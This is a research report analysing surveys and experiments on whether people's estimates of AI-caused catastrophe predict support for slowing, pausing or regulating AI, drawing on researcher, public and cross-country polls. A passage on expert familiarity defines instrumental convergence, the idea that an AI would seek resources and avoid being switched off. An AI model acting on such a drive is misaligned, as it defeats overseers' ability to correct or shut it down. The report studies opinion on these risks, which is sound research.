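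If a poll asked whether companies should build superintelligence without public agreement, a large majority would probably say no. Their answers would reflect a mix of belief in consent, distrust of companies and fear of the technology. Pollsters could separate these reasons by asking opponents whether they would accept superintelligence if scientists agreed that it was safe but most of the public opposed it, and then whether they would accept it if the public had approved it in a fair vote. People who care about consent should change their answer in the second case, even if they would have voted no themselves. None of the polls described so far asked these questions.

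### Separating moral objections from fear

To show that moral views affect policy preferences independently of risk estimates, researchers would need to vary the two separately. They could describe a planned AI system to randomly assigned groups. Each group would be told that the system's chance of causing extinction was either one in ten or one in a million, and that the public had either approved it or not been consulted. If only risk mattered, public approval would not change support for a ban. If consent mattered too, support for a ban would be higher without public approval at both levels of risk. A similar experiment could vary whether the system had feelings, to test the objection to creating minds.

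Such an experiment would work only if respondents accepted its premises. Many wouldn't believe odds of one in a million, and some would take a company's failure to consult the public as a sign of recklessness. Researchers could ask respondents to estimate the odds themselves after reading the description, but excluding everyone who doubted the stated odds would raise the same problem as the screening in the food studies. It would be better to test beforehand, on a subject other than AI, whether people can reason about an imagined case.

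For a rougher test using existing data, an analyst could count the respondents to the AIMS supplement who disagreed with all four statements about risk but still supported a ban on sentient AI. If there were many, fear of the listed harms couldn't explain their views, though they might have other harms in mind.

There is good evidence that moral language about genetically modified food expresses fear of harm. Perceived risk predicted policy views much better than disgust did, and most opponents accepted the food once they imagined it was safe. The same explanation is plausible for AI but almost untested. Some people may instead call AI dangerous because they think it is wrong. This could explain some of the correlation that Bullock and colleagues found between perceived risk and support for bans, and better evidence that AI was safe would do little to change these people's minds.

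## Surveys of AI researchers, safety specialists and officials

A weak link between the public's catastrophe estimates and their policy views could arise because the estimates are guesses. AI researchers have had more reason to think about the odds. Half of those in the latest large survey put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more, but as many of them preferred faster progress as slower.

### The AI Impacts surveys

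Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. The survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace and colleagues is the third in this series. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the fourth, which dates from December 2024 but was not published until September 2026. The table compares these two surveys. Its 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

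| | Autumn 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment (general wording) | 5% | 10% |
| Gave at least a 10% chance | 37.8–51.4%, depending on wording | 51%, all wordings combined |
| Prefer faster progress | 38.4% | 34% |
| Prefer the current pace | 27% | 29% |
| Prefer slower progress | 34.7% | 34% |
| Prefer *much* slower progress (included in the row above) | 5% | 9% |
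| Want more priority for safety research | about 70% | 72% |

The doubling of the median exaggerates how much opinion changed. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once just over half answer 10% or above. The mean rose much less, from about 16% to 18.3%.

The share who preferred slower progress did not rise, but more respondents chose "much slower" (up from 5% to 9%) and fewer chose "somewhat slower" (down from about 30% to 25%). Support for faster progress also fell slightly. These changes are roughly what one would expect if researchers' views on pace depended a little on their catastrophe estimates, but they are small, and the two editions sampled different people.

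The question about pace asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, which is also not quite a policy question. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* presented the 2023 answers as relevant to whether AI development needs a pause, but respondents could not choose a pause.

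A more recent survey included a pause as an answer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026 about the most advanced systems. Of these, 39.2% wanted development slowed, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. The combined 55% for slowing or pausing is well above the 34% who preferred slower progress in December 2024. Alarming incidents at AI companies during the summer may have changed some minds, but the Cybernews question was also different, and a sample of this size has a margin of error of about 10 points even if it is representative, which is doubtful.

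### Optimists who expect a serious risk

Researchers who give worrying odds of catastrophe are often optimistic overall. In the 2023 survey, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% (about a third of all respondents) still gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

The reverse combination was also common. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of extremely *good* outcomes.

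These answers make the split over pace less surprising. A person who thinks AI has a 70% chance of going well and a 10% chance of ending in disaster may care deeply about both outcomes. Their view on slowing progress depends on which outcome a change of pace would affect more, and the survey had no question about this.

Researchers also disagree greatly about the size of the risk. Hanania gives a median estimate of 10% for December 2024, with a quarter of researchers putting the chance of catastrophe at 1% or less and a quarter putting it at 25% or more. Differences this large should make any link with views on pace easier to detect.

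### Whether the same researchers are worried and cautious

In 2024, many researchers who saw a high risk of catastrophe did not prefer slower progress. Of all those surveyed, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but only 34% preferred slower progress. Ignoring sampling error, this means that at least 17% of the sample, or a third of those who put the risk at 10% or more, did not prefer slower progress.

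The totals don't show whether support for slower AI progress differs with researchers' catastrophe estimates. Support could be anywhere from 0% to 67% among researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and from 0% to 69% among the rest. Anywhere from none to all of the 26% of respondents who put the chance at 25% or higher may have wanted AI to slow down.

A cross-tabulation of researchers' preferred pace of AI progress by their catastrophe estimates would show whether the two are related, but AI Impacts doesn't seem to have published one. The materials to make one are available. AI Impacts links to open-source code and a reanalysis of the 2023 survey, and *2022 AI expert survey results* provides that year's anonymised data for download.

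Researchers should be able to cross-tabulate the 2023 survey's answers about pace with its risk estimates, even though Grace and colleagues showed many questions only to random subsets of respondents to keep the questionnaire short. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes similar to extinction, so anyone who completed it and had the pace question should also have given a risk estimate.

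Suppose 700 people answered both questions, and half of them put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. The difference between the halves in support for slower progress would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The analysis would almost certainly detect a gap of 20 points, such as 44% support in the more worried half and 24% in the less worried half, but it could easily miss a gap of 5 points.

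The second question on extreme outcomes, which asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, would also help measure risk. Combining the share they gave to the worst outcome with their direct estimate of the chance of extinction should reduce random error in the measure. However, only the five-outcome question assumes that machines have come to outperform people at every task.

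### Objections to the surveys

Soon after the 2023 results appeared, *Scientific American* published a critical article, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024). Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who had taken part in the survey, objected that it emphasised speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen, and that such vague talk distracts from more urgent problems. Grace replied that it is important to know whether AI researchers believe the risk is real, though other things matter too, and that different concerns about AI all add to the case for care.

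Van Erven's point about mechanisms is fair, because respondents may have had very different events in mind, but the vagueness didn't necessarily inflate the estimates. The one wording of the three that named a mechanism, human inability to control future AI, produced a median of 10%, while the general wording and a version limited to the next hundred years each produced 5%. Extinction through loss of control can't be more probable than extinction caused by AI in any way, so describing how a catastrophe might happen seems to have made it more believable.

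Others have objected that only some respondents saw each version of the extinction question. AI Impacts replies that four versions, counting the one about extremely bad outcomes, gave similar results across thousands of researchers. In 2023 the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. This is good evidence that the headline figure doesn't depend on one small group or one odd phrase, but it doesn't rule out that researchers answered every version by picking a small, respectable-sounding number.

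Non-response is a more serious problem. For the 2024 edition, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Among respondents, 51% put the risk at 10% or higher. If researchers who gave such estimates were twice as likely to answer as others, the share among everyone invited would be only 34%.

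This bias would affect the overall results more than the link between catastrophe estimates and views on the pace of AI development. If worried researchers are overrepresented, the field looks more worried than it is, but their views on pace can still be compared with those of other respondents. The comparison would mislead only if the decision to respond depended on a combination of the two views, for example if worried researchers who want AI to slow down were especially likely to respond.

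Portfolio also notes that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from. The results were more than 18 months old when they appeared. They predate the incidents and resignations of summer 2026, so the even split over pace may no longer hold.

A common objection to such surveys is that AI researchers are not trained forecasters, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. This matters much less for this report's question than for estimating the true risk, because a researcher's policy view can follow a mistaken estimate as closely as a correct one.

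### Other worries, and more safety research

Researchers worry more about other harms than about AI itself causing a catastrophe. According to Portfolio, 83% of respondents in December 2024 thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about AI making false information easier to spread, and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% said the same about dangerous groups gaining access to powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian governments controlling their populations, and growing inequality. The figure was 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

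Extinction ranks even lower in answers to open questions. Portfolio cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Portfolio points out that researchers can consider an extreme risk far from negligible and still worry more about other things day to day. Similarly, the British public rarely named AI when Rethink Priorities asked them to list likely causes of extinction.

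Even specialists in AI risk do not agree on one leading concern. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose which three of 24 kinds of risk worried them most for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5%. The top result is only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if everyone had chosen at random. The five-year horizon probably made the experts focus less on extinction.

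These other worries could be why some researchers want to slow down. In the Cybernews survey, 37.9% thought misuse by people was the greatest risk of the next ten years, 28.2% named structural effects such as concentration of power, and 20.4% named misalignment, where AI pursues goals its designers did not intend. Since 55% favoured slowing or a pause, at least 34% of the sample favoured one of them without naming misalignment as the greatest risk. Some of these people may still fear extinction, because misuse could also cause it.

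Researchers agree much more about safety research than about pace. In 2023, a third of respondents wanted society to prioritise safety research "much more", over double the share in 2016. In December 2024, 72% wanted it to have more priority, while less than half that share preferred slower progress, so at least 38% wanted more safety research without preferring a slower pace.

That combination is coherent, since safety research may reduce the risk without delaying the benefits. But it was easy to agree, because respondents didn't have to say what should receive less money or attention, and many of them might benefit from new funding. If the survey had asked whether companies should divert a third of their computing power from building better models to safety research, the answers might have been more divided, as they were over pace.

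### Familiarity with the arguments

Researchers may disagree about AI risk partly because many of them don't know the arguments for it. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Most (78%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with concepts like this one.

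Field's finding suggests that learning the arguments makes people more concerned. It is equally possible that people who are already concerned read more about safety, while those who find the subject implausible never start. Someone can also know the idea without knowing the term. Researchers could separate these explanations by presenting the arguments to a randomly chosen group of unconvinced experts and checking whether their estimates rise.

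Such an experiment would not show whether the experts' policy views would change, because an expert who agrees that researchers should be concerned could want faster progress, more safety research, or both.

### Safety leaders and company employees

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates than other researchers. At the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, 59 participants answered a survey and allowed the organisers to share their responses. Their median estimate was 25%, which would be at the upper quartile of the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts.

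This comparison can't show that high estimates lead people to support particular policies. Many people enter AI safety because they already think the risk is high, and those who come to think it is low have less reason to stay. The safety community also shares many other beliefs, including about which policies would work. If its leaders favour stricter policy than other researchers, any of these could be the reason.

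People in the field with similar catastrophe estimates make different choices. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the companies of recklessly racing to build systems they can't fully control or understand, according to the Los Angeles Times. Evan Hubinger publicly echoed his concern about extinction but kept working at Anthropic. Smartmania reports that Jeffrey Ladish, another former Anthropic employee, left because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight.

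By then, Palisade Research, a non-profit, had published interviews with twelve current and former employees, including Ladish. Palisade acknowledges that the group is unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams were overrepresented. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, pointed to a bias in the other direction when she encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

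Open letters have the same problem on a larger scale. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter entitled *Pacing the Frontier*. Concern about the pace of development therefore extends beyond a few dissidents, but the letter doesn't show what proportion of employees share it. The signatories would be 11% of a workforce of 10,000 but about 2% of a workforce of 50,000. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their careers or never seen the letter.

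The signatures also can't establish a link with catastrophe estimates, because signers don't give a probability. An employee who fears extinction and one who fears cyberattacks or mass unemployment might sign the same text. A confidential survey of a random sample of employees at several companies, with questions about both risk and pace, would be far more informative. It would also fill the gap in AI Impacts' coverage of the leading laboratories.

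### Experts, the public and officials

AI experts' optimism does not seem to make them much less favourable to regulation than the public. Portfolio reports that in Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. Yet majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

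If demand for regulation depended mainly on how well people expect AI to turn out, a 39-point gap in optimism should have produced a large gap in that demand. The Georgia Tech computing students described earlier also had high hopes for AI but ordinary views on regulating it. However, experts and the public differ in many other ways, which may have cancelled out the effect of optimism. For example, experts know more about how AI fails and may have clearer ideas about which rules would help.

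Optimists can reasonably favour regulation while opposing a pause, so the two groups would probably have disagreed more if they had been asked about a pause.

The best evidence on officials' expectations and policy views comes from a survey of local US elected officials by Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues. A majority supported government oversight of AI. The harms they most expected included surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, so their support for oversight doesn't seem to depend on a fear of extinction. Republican officials moved towards majority support between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. They could have changed their minds because they came to see more danger, or because AI had become a subject on which politicians needed an opinion.

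Foreign policy experts, who have more experience of international agreements, are pessimistic about governance. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, surveyed 350 of them about the state of AI in 2035. It reports that more than 80% expected governance to be fragmented and only 5% expected domestic institutions, such as courts and regulators, to keep up with AI. Someone with these expectations might want AI to slow down so that institutions can catch up, or might conclude that no government could enforce a slowdown.

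### Why a worried researcher might not want slower progress

The most obvious reason is that researchers expect more from AI. In the earlier illustration, a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, and delay is a loss of 6 for a typical person and 18 for an optimist. The table gives the share of the risk that a slowdown would have to remove to be worthwhile, at each quartile of the 2024 estimates:

| Estimated risk | Delay is a loss of 6 | Delay is a loss of 18 |
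|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | Never worthwhile |
| 10% | 6% | 18% |
| 25% | 2.4% | 7.2% |

A researcher with the median catastrophe estimate and high hopes for AI should therefore want slower progress only if it would remove nearly a fifth of the risk. That is a demanding condition for someone unsure how the extra time would be used. At an estimate of 25%, an equally hopeful researcher should want slower progress even if it would remove only about a fourteenth of the risk. If many researchers with estimates that high still preferred faster progress, expected benefits alone would be a weak explanation, and they would have to doubt that slowing down helps.

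*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Yet they suggested different remedies, and some explained why certain remedies might be worse than the problem. The interviews show that researchers who agree about a risk can still disagree about what to do, though the sample is too small to show how widespread this is.

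Many doubts about slowing down concern whether it is feasible. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to slow the race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. But such doubts can't explain the answers to AI Impacts' question if respondents assumed, as instructed, that every project's speed would change equally.

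Timing could explain some of these answers. The pace question covered only the next five years, but the 2024 respondents' combined forecast did not give machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task until 2042. A researcher who expects the danger to come from such machines might want rapid progress now and caution later. This explanation weakens as the forecast date gets closer, and the date had already moved up from 2047 in the 2023 forecast.

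Other researchers may prefer technical remedies. If they expect safety research to remove most of the risk, slowing down would add little protection and delay the benefits. Some may also think that safety research can't advance without more capable systems to study, so slowing AI development could delay safety solutions as well as dangerous systems. The large majority in favor of more safety research is consistent with this explanation, but people who want AI to slow down presumably want more safety research too.

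Finally, researchers have a personal interest in faster AI progress, which brings them funding, status and interesting work. This probably affects their views. It could lower their catastrophe estimates, which would strengthen the link between those estimates and their policy preferences. Or it could leave the estimates unchanged but make researchers more likely to believe that slowing down would fail, which would weaken the link.

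## Comparisons between countries

AI experts are far more hopeful about AI than the US public but not much less supportive of regulation. Comparing countries is another way to test whether hope reduces support for regulation. In recent surveys it sometimes seems to, but the result depends heavily on what the pollster means by regulation, and a pattern across countries may not hold among individuals within them.

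### Hope, worry and regulation in nine countries

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries from the first half of 2025. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. Pew also asked whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, but not whether they wanted regulation.

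Two other surveys did ask whether people wanted regulation. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes an Ipsos and Google poll that made people in 21 countries choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation and protecting affected industries through regulation. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and asked how much they agreed that "AI requires regulation".

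| Country | More excited than concerned about AI in daily life (Pew) | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Put protecting industries through regulation ahead of advances through innovation (Ipsos and Google) | "AI requires regulation", average from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) (Lundgren and Tallberg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10% | 50% | 44% | 5.40 |
| Brazil | 10% | 48% | 38% | 5.28 |
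| United Kingdom | 13% | 39% | 46% | 5.54 |
| South Africa | 18% | 30% | 53% | 5.07 |
| Germany | 17% | 29% | 37% | 5.30 |
| Nigeria | 20% | 24% | 29% | – |
| India | 16% | 19% | 54% | 4.77 |
| South Korea | 22% | 16% | 30% | – |
| China | – | – | – | 5.59 |

South Korea and Nigeria fit the idea that publics more hopeful about AI want less regulation, but India and South Africa don't. Across the 17 countries covered by both Pew and the Ipsos-Google poll, the correlation between the share of people mainly concerned about AI and the share choosing regulation is about 0.3, which could easily be due to chance. Excluding India and South Africa would raise it to almost 0.8, but the only reason to exclude them is that they don't fit the pattern.

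The last two columns also rank countries differently. India was the most in favour of regulation of the 21 countries in the Ipsos-Google poll, but the least in favour of the seven that Lundgren and Tallberg covered. Across the six countries with both figures, the two measures correlate at about −0.6. Fear of job losses might explain the difference, because the Ipsos-Google question is about protecting industries. That explanation seems to fit India poorly, however, since Stanford HAI reports that more than 60% of Indians expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates.

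Hopeful and worried publics both want some rules on AI. In Ipsos' 2025 survey of 30 countries, 79% of respondents agreed that products and services should have to disclose their use of AI, with majority support in more than one region. None of these surveys reports views on slowing or pausing AI, which should depend more on how hopeful people are.

### Two hopeful countries that want regulation

China most clearly combines optimism about AI with strong support for regulating it. Of the seven samples in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, respondents in China were the most inclined to see AI as an opportunity and agreed most that it requires regulation.

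Respondents in India and China showed little preference for safety over innovation in a survey experiment. Each person compared nine pairs of proposed rules for AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether they put governments or technology firms in charge, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Aiming for safety rather than innovation made a proposal 22 percentage points more likely to be chosen in the United Kingdom, 21 in Germany and 17 in the United States, but only 3 in India and 1 in China. Chinese respondents cared more about who made the rules, and were 10 points more likely to choose a proposal that put the government in charge.

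Someone who is hopeful about AI may therefore want the state to direct it without wanting the state to hold it back. Lundgren and Tallberg's results are also relevant to an international pause. People in China preferred national rules to international ones, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries favoured international rules.

China may rank first for general support partly because of how people there use rating scales. Chinese respondents gave higher ratings than others to every kind of proposal, including those they liked least, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to answering style. Chinese respondents' answers on whether AI requires regulation also varied much less than answers elsewhere. When the researchers held age, education, income and several attitudes constant, average support was about 0.3 points lower in China than in the United Kingdom, but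 Chinese respondents were still more likely to agree at least mildly.

India's 54% support for regulation comes from a forced-choice question, so a habit of agreeing can't explain it. But India's low average in the seven-country survey may partly reflect careless answers. About 53% of Indian respondents failed a demanding attention check, compared with 31% in China and 44% in the United States. If everyone who failed had answered at random, averaging 4, the attentive respondents would average about 5.6 in India and 6.5 in the United States. Carelessness could therefore have lowered India's score substantially, but it wouldn't explain why India scores below the United States.

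### Patterns between countries and within them

Even if hopeful countries did want more regulation, hopeful people might want less. Imagine two countries of equal size:

| | Share who are worried | Support for regulation among the worried | Support among everyone else | Support overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful country | 20% | 90% | 70% | 74% |
| Worried country | 60% | 70% | 50% | 62% |

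In both countries, worried people are 20 points more supportive of regulation than other people in their country. Yet overall support is higher in the hopeful country, because something other than worry, such as a tradition of strong government, raises support among everyone there. The ecological fallacy is inferring a link among individuals from a pattern among groups.

Merging the two samples would also be misleading, because the gap in support between worried people and others would shrink from 20 points to 12 (75% versus 63%).

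Lundgren and Tallberg avoided this problem with a regression that gives each country its own baseline, so it compares people with others in the same country. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than people who saw it as more of an opportunity. The model also controlled for demographics, knowledge of AI, ideology and trust. This is good evidence of a link within countries on average, but the paper doesn't estimate the link separately for each country, so it could be absent or even reversed in one or two.

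People who called AI neither an opportunity nor a risk scored 0.21 points lower on support for regulation than those who saw an opportunity. Some of them may have had no opinion and chosen the midpoint of both scales, which would put them well below the average for regulation.

When all seven samples are merged, the correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation is 0.11, far below the 0.60 that Bullock and colleagues found for slowing AI in the United States. Noise in Lundgren and Tallberg's single questions can explain only part of the gap, since correcting for attenuation would raise 0.11 only to 0.22 even if each question's reliability were as low as 0.5. The dip at the midpoint and the merging of countries may also lower the correlation. Another likely reason is that agreeing that AI requires regulation commits people to very little, so even those who see little risk can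 agree.

The results for unpredictability are harder to interpret. In the merged data, people who found AI's consequences unpredictable were very slightly less supportive of regulation (−0.07), and the regression with national baselines did not include this question. The negative result could partly reflect some respondents' habit of choosing high numbers, because "very predictable" and "strongly agree" were both at the high end of their scales.

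The earlier finding that people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable had a stronger preference for safety also comes from comparisons that pool the seven countries. Chinese respondents were both unusually hopeful and nearly indifferent between safety and innovation, which could explain part of this difference.

### Possible reasons for the differences

Economic growth is a popular explanation for hope about AI. According to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those most convinced that it will help their economies. But this finding relates one opinion of AI to another, and a generally favourable view of AI could produce both. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that a desire for growth explains the weak preference for safety in China and India, but they did not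 test this.

National income alone explains little of the difference in concern about AI between countries. In Pew's survey, the five countries with the most concerned publics include the United States, Australia and Brazil, while the five with the least concerned include South Korea, Israel, India and Nigeria, so both groups contain rich and poor countries. None of these surveys tested whether hope depends on how fast incomes are growing.

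Trust in government is a more plausible explanation for hope about AI. In the Ipsos survey, 81% of people in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States, the lowest share of any country. Poushter and colleagues found that people more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. Japan is an exception, since only 32% of people there trusted their government to regulate AI in the Ipsos survey, but only 28% were mainly concerned about AI in Pew's.

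Trust in government explains less of the demand for regulation. In the seven-country data, people with more confidence in their government saw AI as less risky (a correlation of −0.26), but confidence in government had no clear association with support for regulation once the regression included other attitudes. In the United States, the AIMS data also showed almost no raw correlation between trust in government and support for slowing AI. Answers about trust may also have little to do with AI. In India, 89% told Pew they trusted their country to regulate AI, though fewer than half had heard or read even a little about it.

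Familiarity with AI could make people more hopeful if it removes their fears. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. Stanford HAI reports that in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, over 80% of employees regularly used AI at work and trust in AI was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half used it regularly and 40–48% trusted it. People may come to trust AI by using it, but those who already trust it may be quicker to start using it.

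Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, the share of people who had heard a lot about AI correlates at about 0.4 with the share mainly concerned about it. The pattern within countries is the opposite. People who are young, well educated or online almost constantly tend to have heard the most about AI, and these groups are generally less worried than others. Non-response may exaggerate this contrast, because about a quarter of Indians gave no answer to the question about concern and excitement, which lowers the shares for both.

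The samples may explain some of the contrast between rich and poor countries. Most Indian employees in the online Melbourne survey regularly used AI at work, but only 14% of Indian adults in Pew's in-person survey said they had heard a lot about it. Employees are not typical of all adults, but a gap this large suggests the online survey missed much of the country. Stanford HAI notes that the Melbourne survey's Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and well educated.

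Researchers have partly tested this explanation. The Melbourne team found that differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. But a villager with little schooling who joins an online panel may still be unlike her neighbours. Only 5% of Lundgren and Tallberg's Indian sample had little education, so weighting made some respondents count up to 17 times as much as the average one. Their experimental results were similar without the weights, but this check can't show what people outside the panel think.

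If people in a country tend to agree with survey statements, they could appear excited, nervous and trusting at once, because Ipsos measures all three by asking whether people agree or disagree with statements. This tendency can't explain all the results, since China and Indonesia were the most excited countries in the Ipsos data, yet fewer than half of their respondents said AI made them nervous. Questions that force a choice largely avoid the problem, and in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey they ranked countries by preference for safety in much the same order as the ratings did.

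None of these surveys linked people's views to the AI coverage they had seen, so the influence of the media is untested. Lundgren and Tallberg included a question about news sources, but it was the attention check, which instructed people to select radio and TikTok regardless of what they used.

### Extinction estimates across countries

None of the multi-country results described here includes a probability of human extinction from AI. Lundgren and Tallberg's questionnaire doesn't mention extinction. Someone could answer its risk question with "always a risk" because they worry about unemployment, or "usually an opportunity" while putting the chance of catastrophe at 5%. Rethink Priorities found that few Britons name AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction, but that survey covered only one country.

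The individual-level evidence on catastrophe estimates in this report comes mostly from the United States. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) urge caution in applying findings from North America and Europe elsewhere, and describe the Global South as starkly under-represented in surveys about AI. Differences in average hope and worry can't show whether the link between extinction estimates and support for a pause is stronger or weaker in India than in America.

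A survey could test this by asking people in several countries how likely extinction is by a fixed date and whether they favour a pause, then reporting the link between the two answers separately for each country. Comparing average estimates would be risky, because people in different countries may round differently or use 50% more often to mean that they don't know. Comparing the link within each country would be safer, provided researchers also measured how reliable the answers were in each country and corrected for any differences.

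## Experiments and repeated surveys: whether policy views move with risk beliefs

The best test of whether policy views respond to catastrophe estimates would be to give randomly chosen people an argument about extinction and then ask them about a pause in AI development. Few experiments have done this. Most published experiments on opinion about AI describe milder harms, such as job losses or disinformation, or report only what people believe.

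### Articles about extinction and support for a pause

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x risk*, Johanna Roniger describes an experiment she ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford, which measured both risk beliefs and policy views. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. A fearful article covered only the dangers, a hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed one moved from fear to hope.

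Participants then rated the level of existential risk from 1 to 7 and answered questions about a six-month pause and a federal agency. Roniger modelled these policy questions on those in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll.

| Outcome | Effect of the articles |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | The fearful article raised it most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one |
| Support for a six-month pause | The fearful article raised it most |
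| Support for a federal agency | All three raised it. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the three did not differ significantly |

The fearful article cut the share of respondents who gave the lowest risk rating to a third of the control group's, and raised the share who gave the highest rating from 2% to 9%.

The result for a pause fits the idea that policy views respond to catastrophe estimates. The result for regulation fits less well, because the article that raised perceived risk most did not raise support most. Roniger attributes this to readers finding the hopeful article more credible and thinking regulation would be more effective. In the earlier notation, the fearful article mainly raised *p*, the risk without the policy, while the hopeful one may have lowered *q*, the risk with it. Both would increase the benefit people expect from regulation.

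This is still thin evidence. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate differences between the articles. Each tone had only one article, so something else about the text could have produced the effect. Roniger advises caution because she tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. In reply to a reader's question, she also said that Republicans perceived more risk than others but were less supportive of regulation, so beliefs about risk evidently didn't override people's general views on government.

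### How far messages move beliefs

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three much larger experiments, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none.

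The researchers tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms and found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, headlines about existential risk lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a borderline result after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment found no such effect.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Such small changes limit how much policy views could be expected to move. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, a rise of 0.25 points is about 0.23 standard deviations. In the regression by Bullock and colleagues, a person one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing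 AI. Even if that whole association were causal, the headlines would raise support by only about 0.11 standard deviations.

Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI policies in their second experiment, though the main article is mostly about beliefs. The experiment had about 750 people per group, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations but not one of 0.11. Finding no effect on policy support would therefore not show that policy views are unrelated to risk beliefs. The data are public, so anyone can compare policy support between the groups.

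Arguments against AI risk can also cancel out arguments for it. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, AI Impacts presented arguments about AI risk to around 570 people. Participants who also saw counterarguments lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. Without counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of only 1.3%. The size of the change also depended on the answer format, so some of the apparent persuasion may come from whether people typed a number or moved a slider.

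Experts may be harder to persuade, but the only randomised test is too small to establish this. In the survey of AI experts described earlier, Field also randomly assigned participants to one of four readings. Three concerned the dangers of advanced technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The fourth was a magazine article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the increase was not statistically significant.

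Field suggests that experts' worldviews are hard to shift. That may be true, but only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 per reading, so only a large effect would have been distinguishable from chance.

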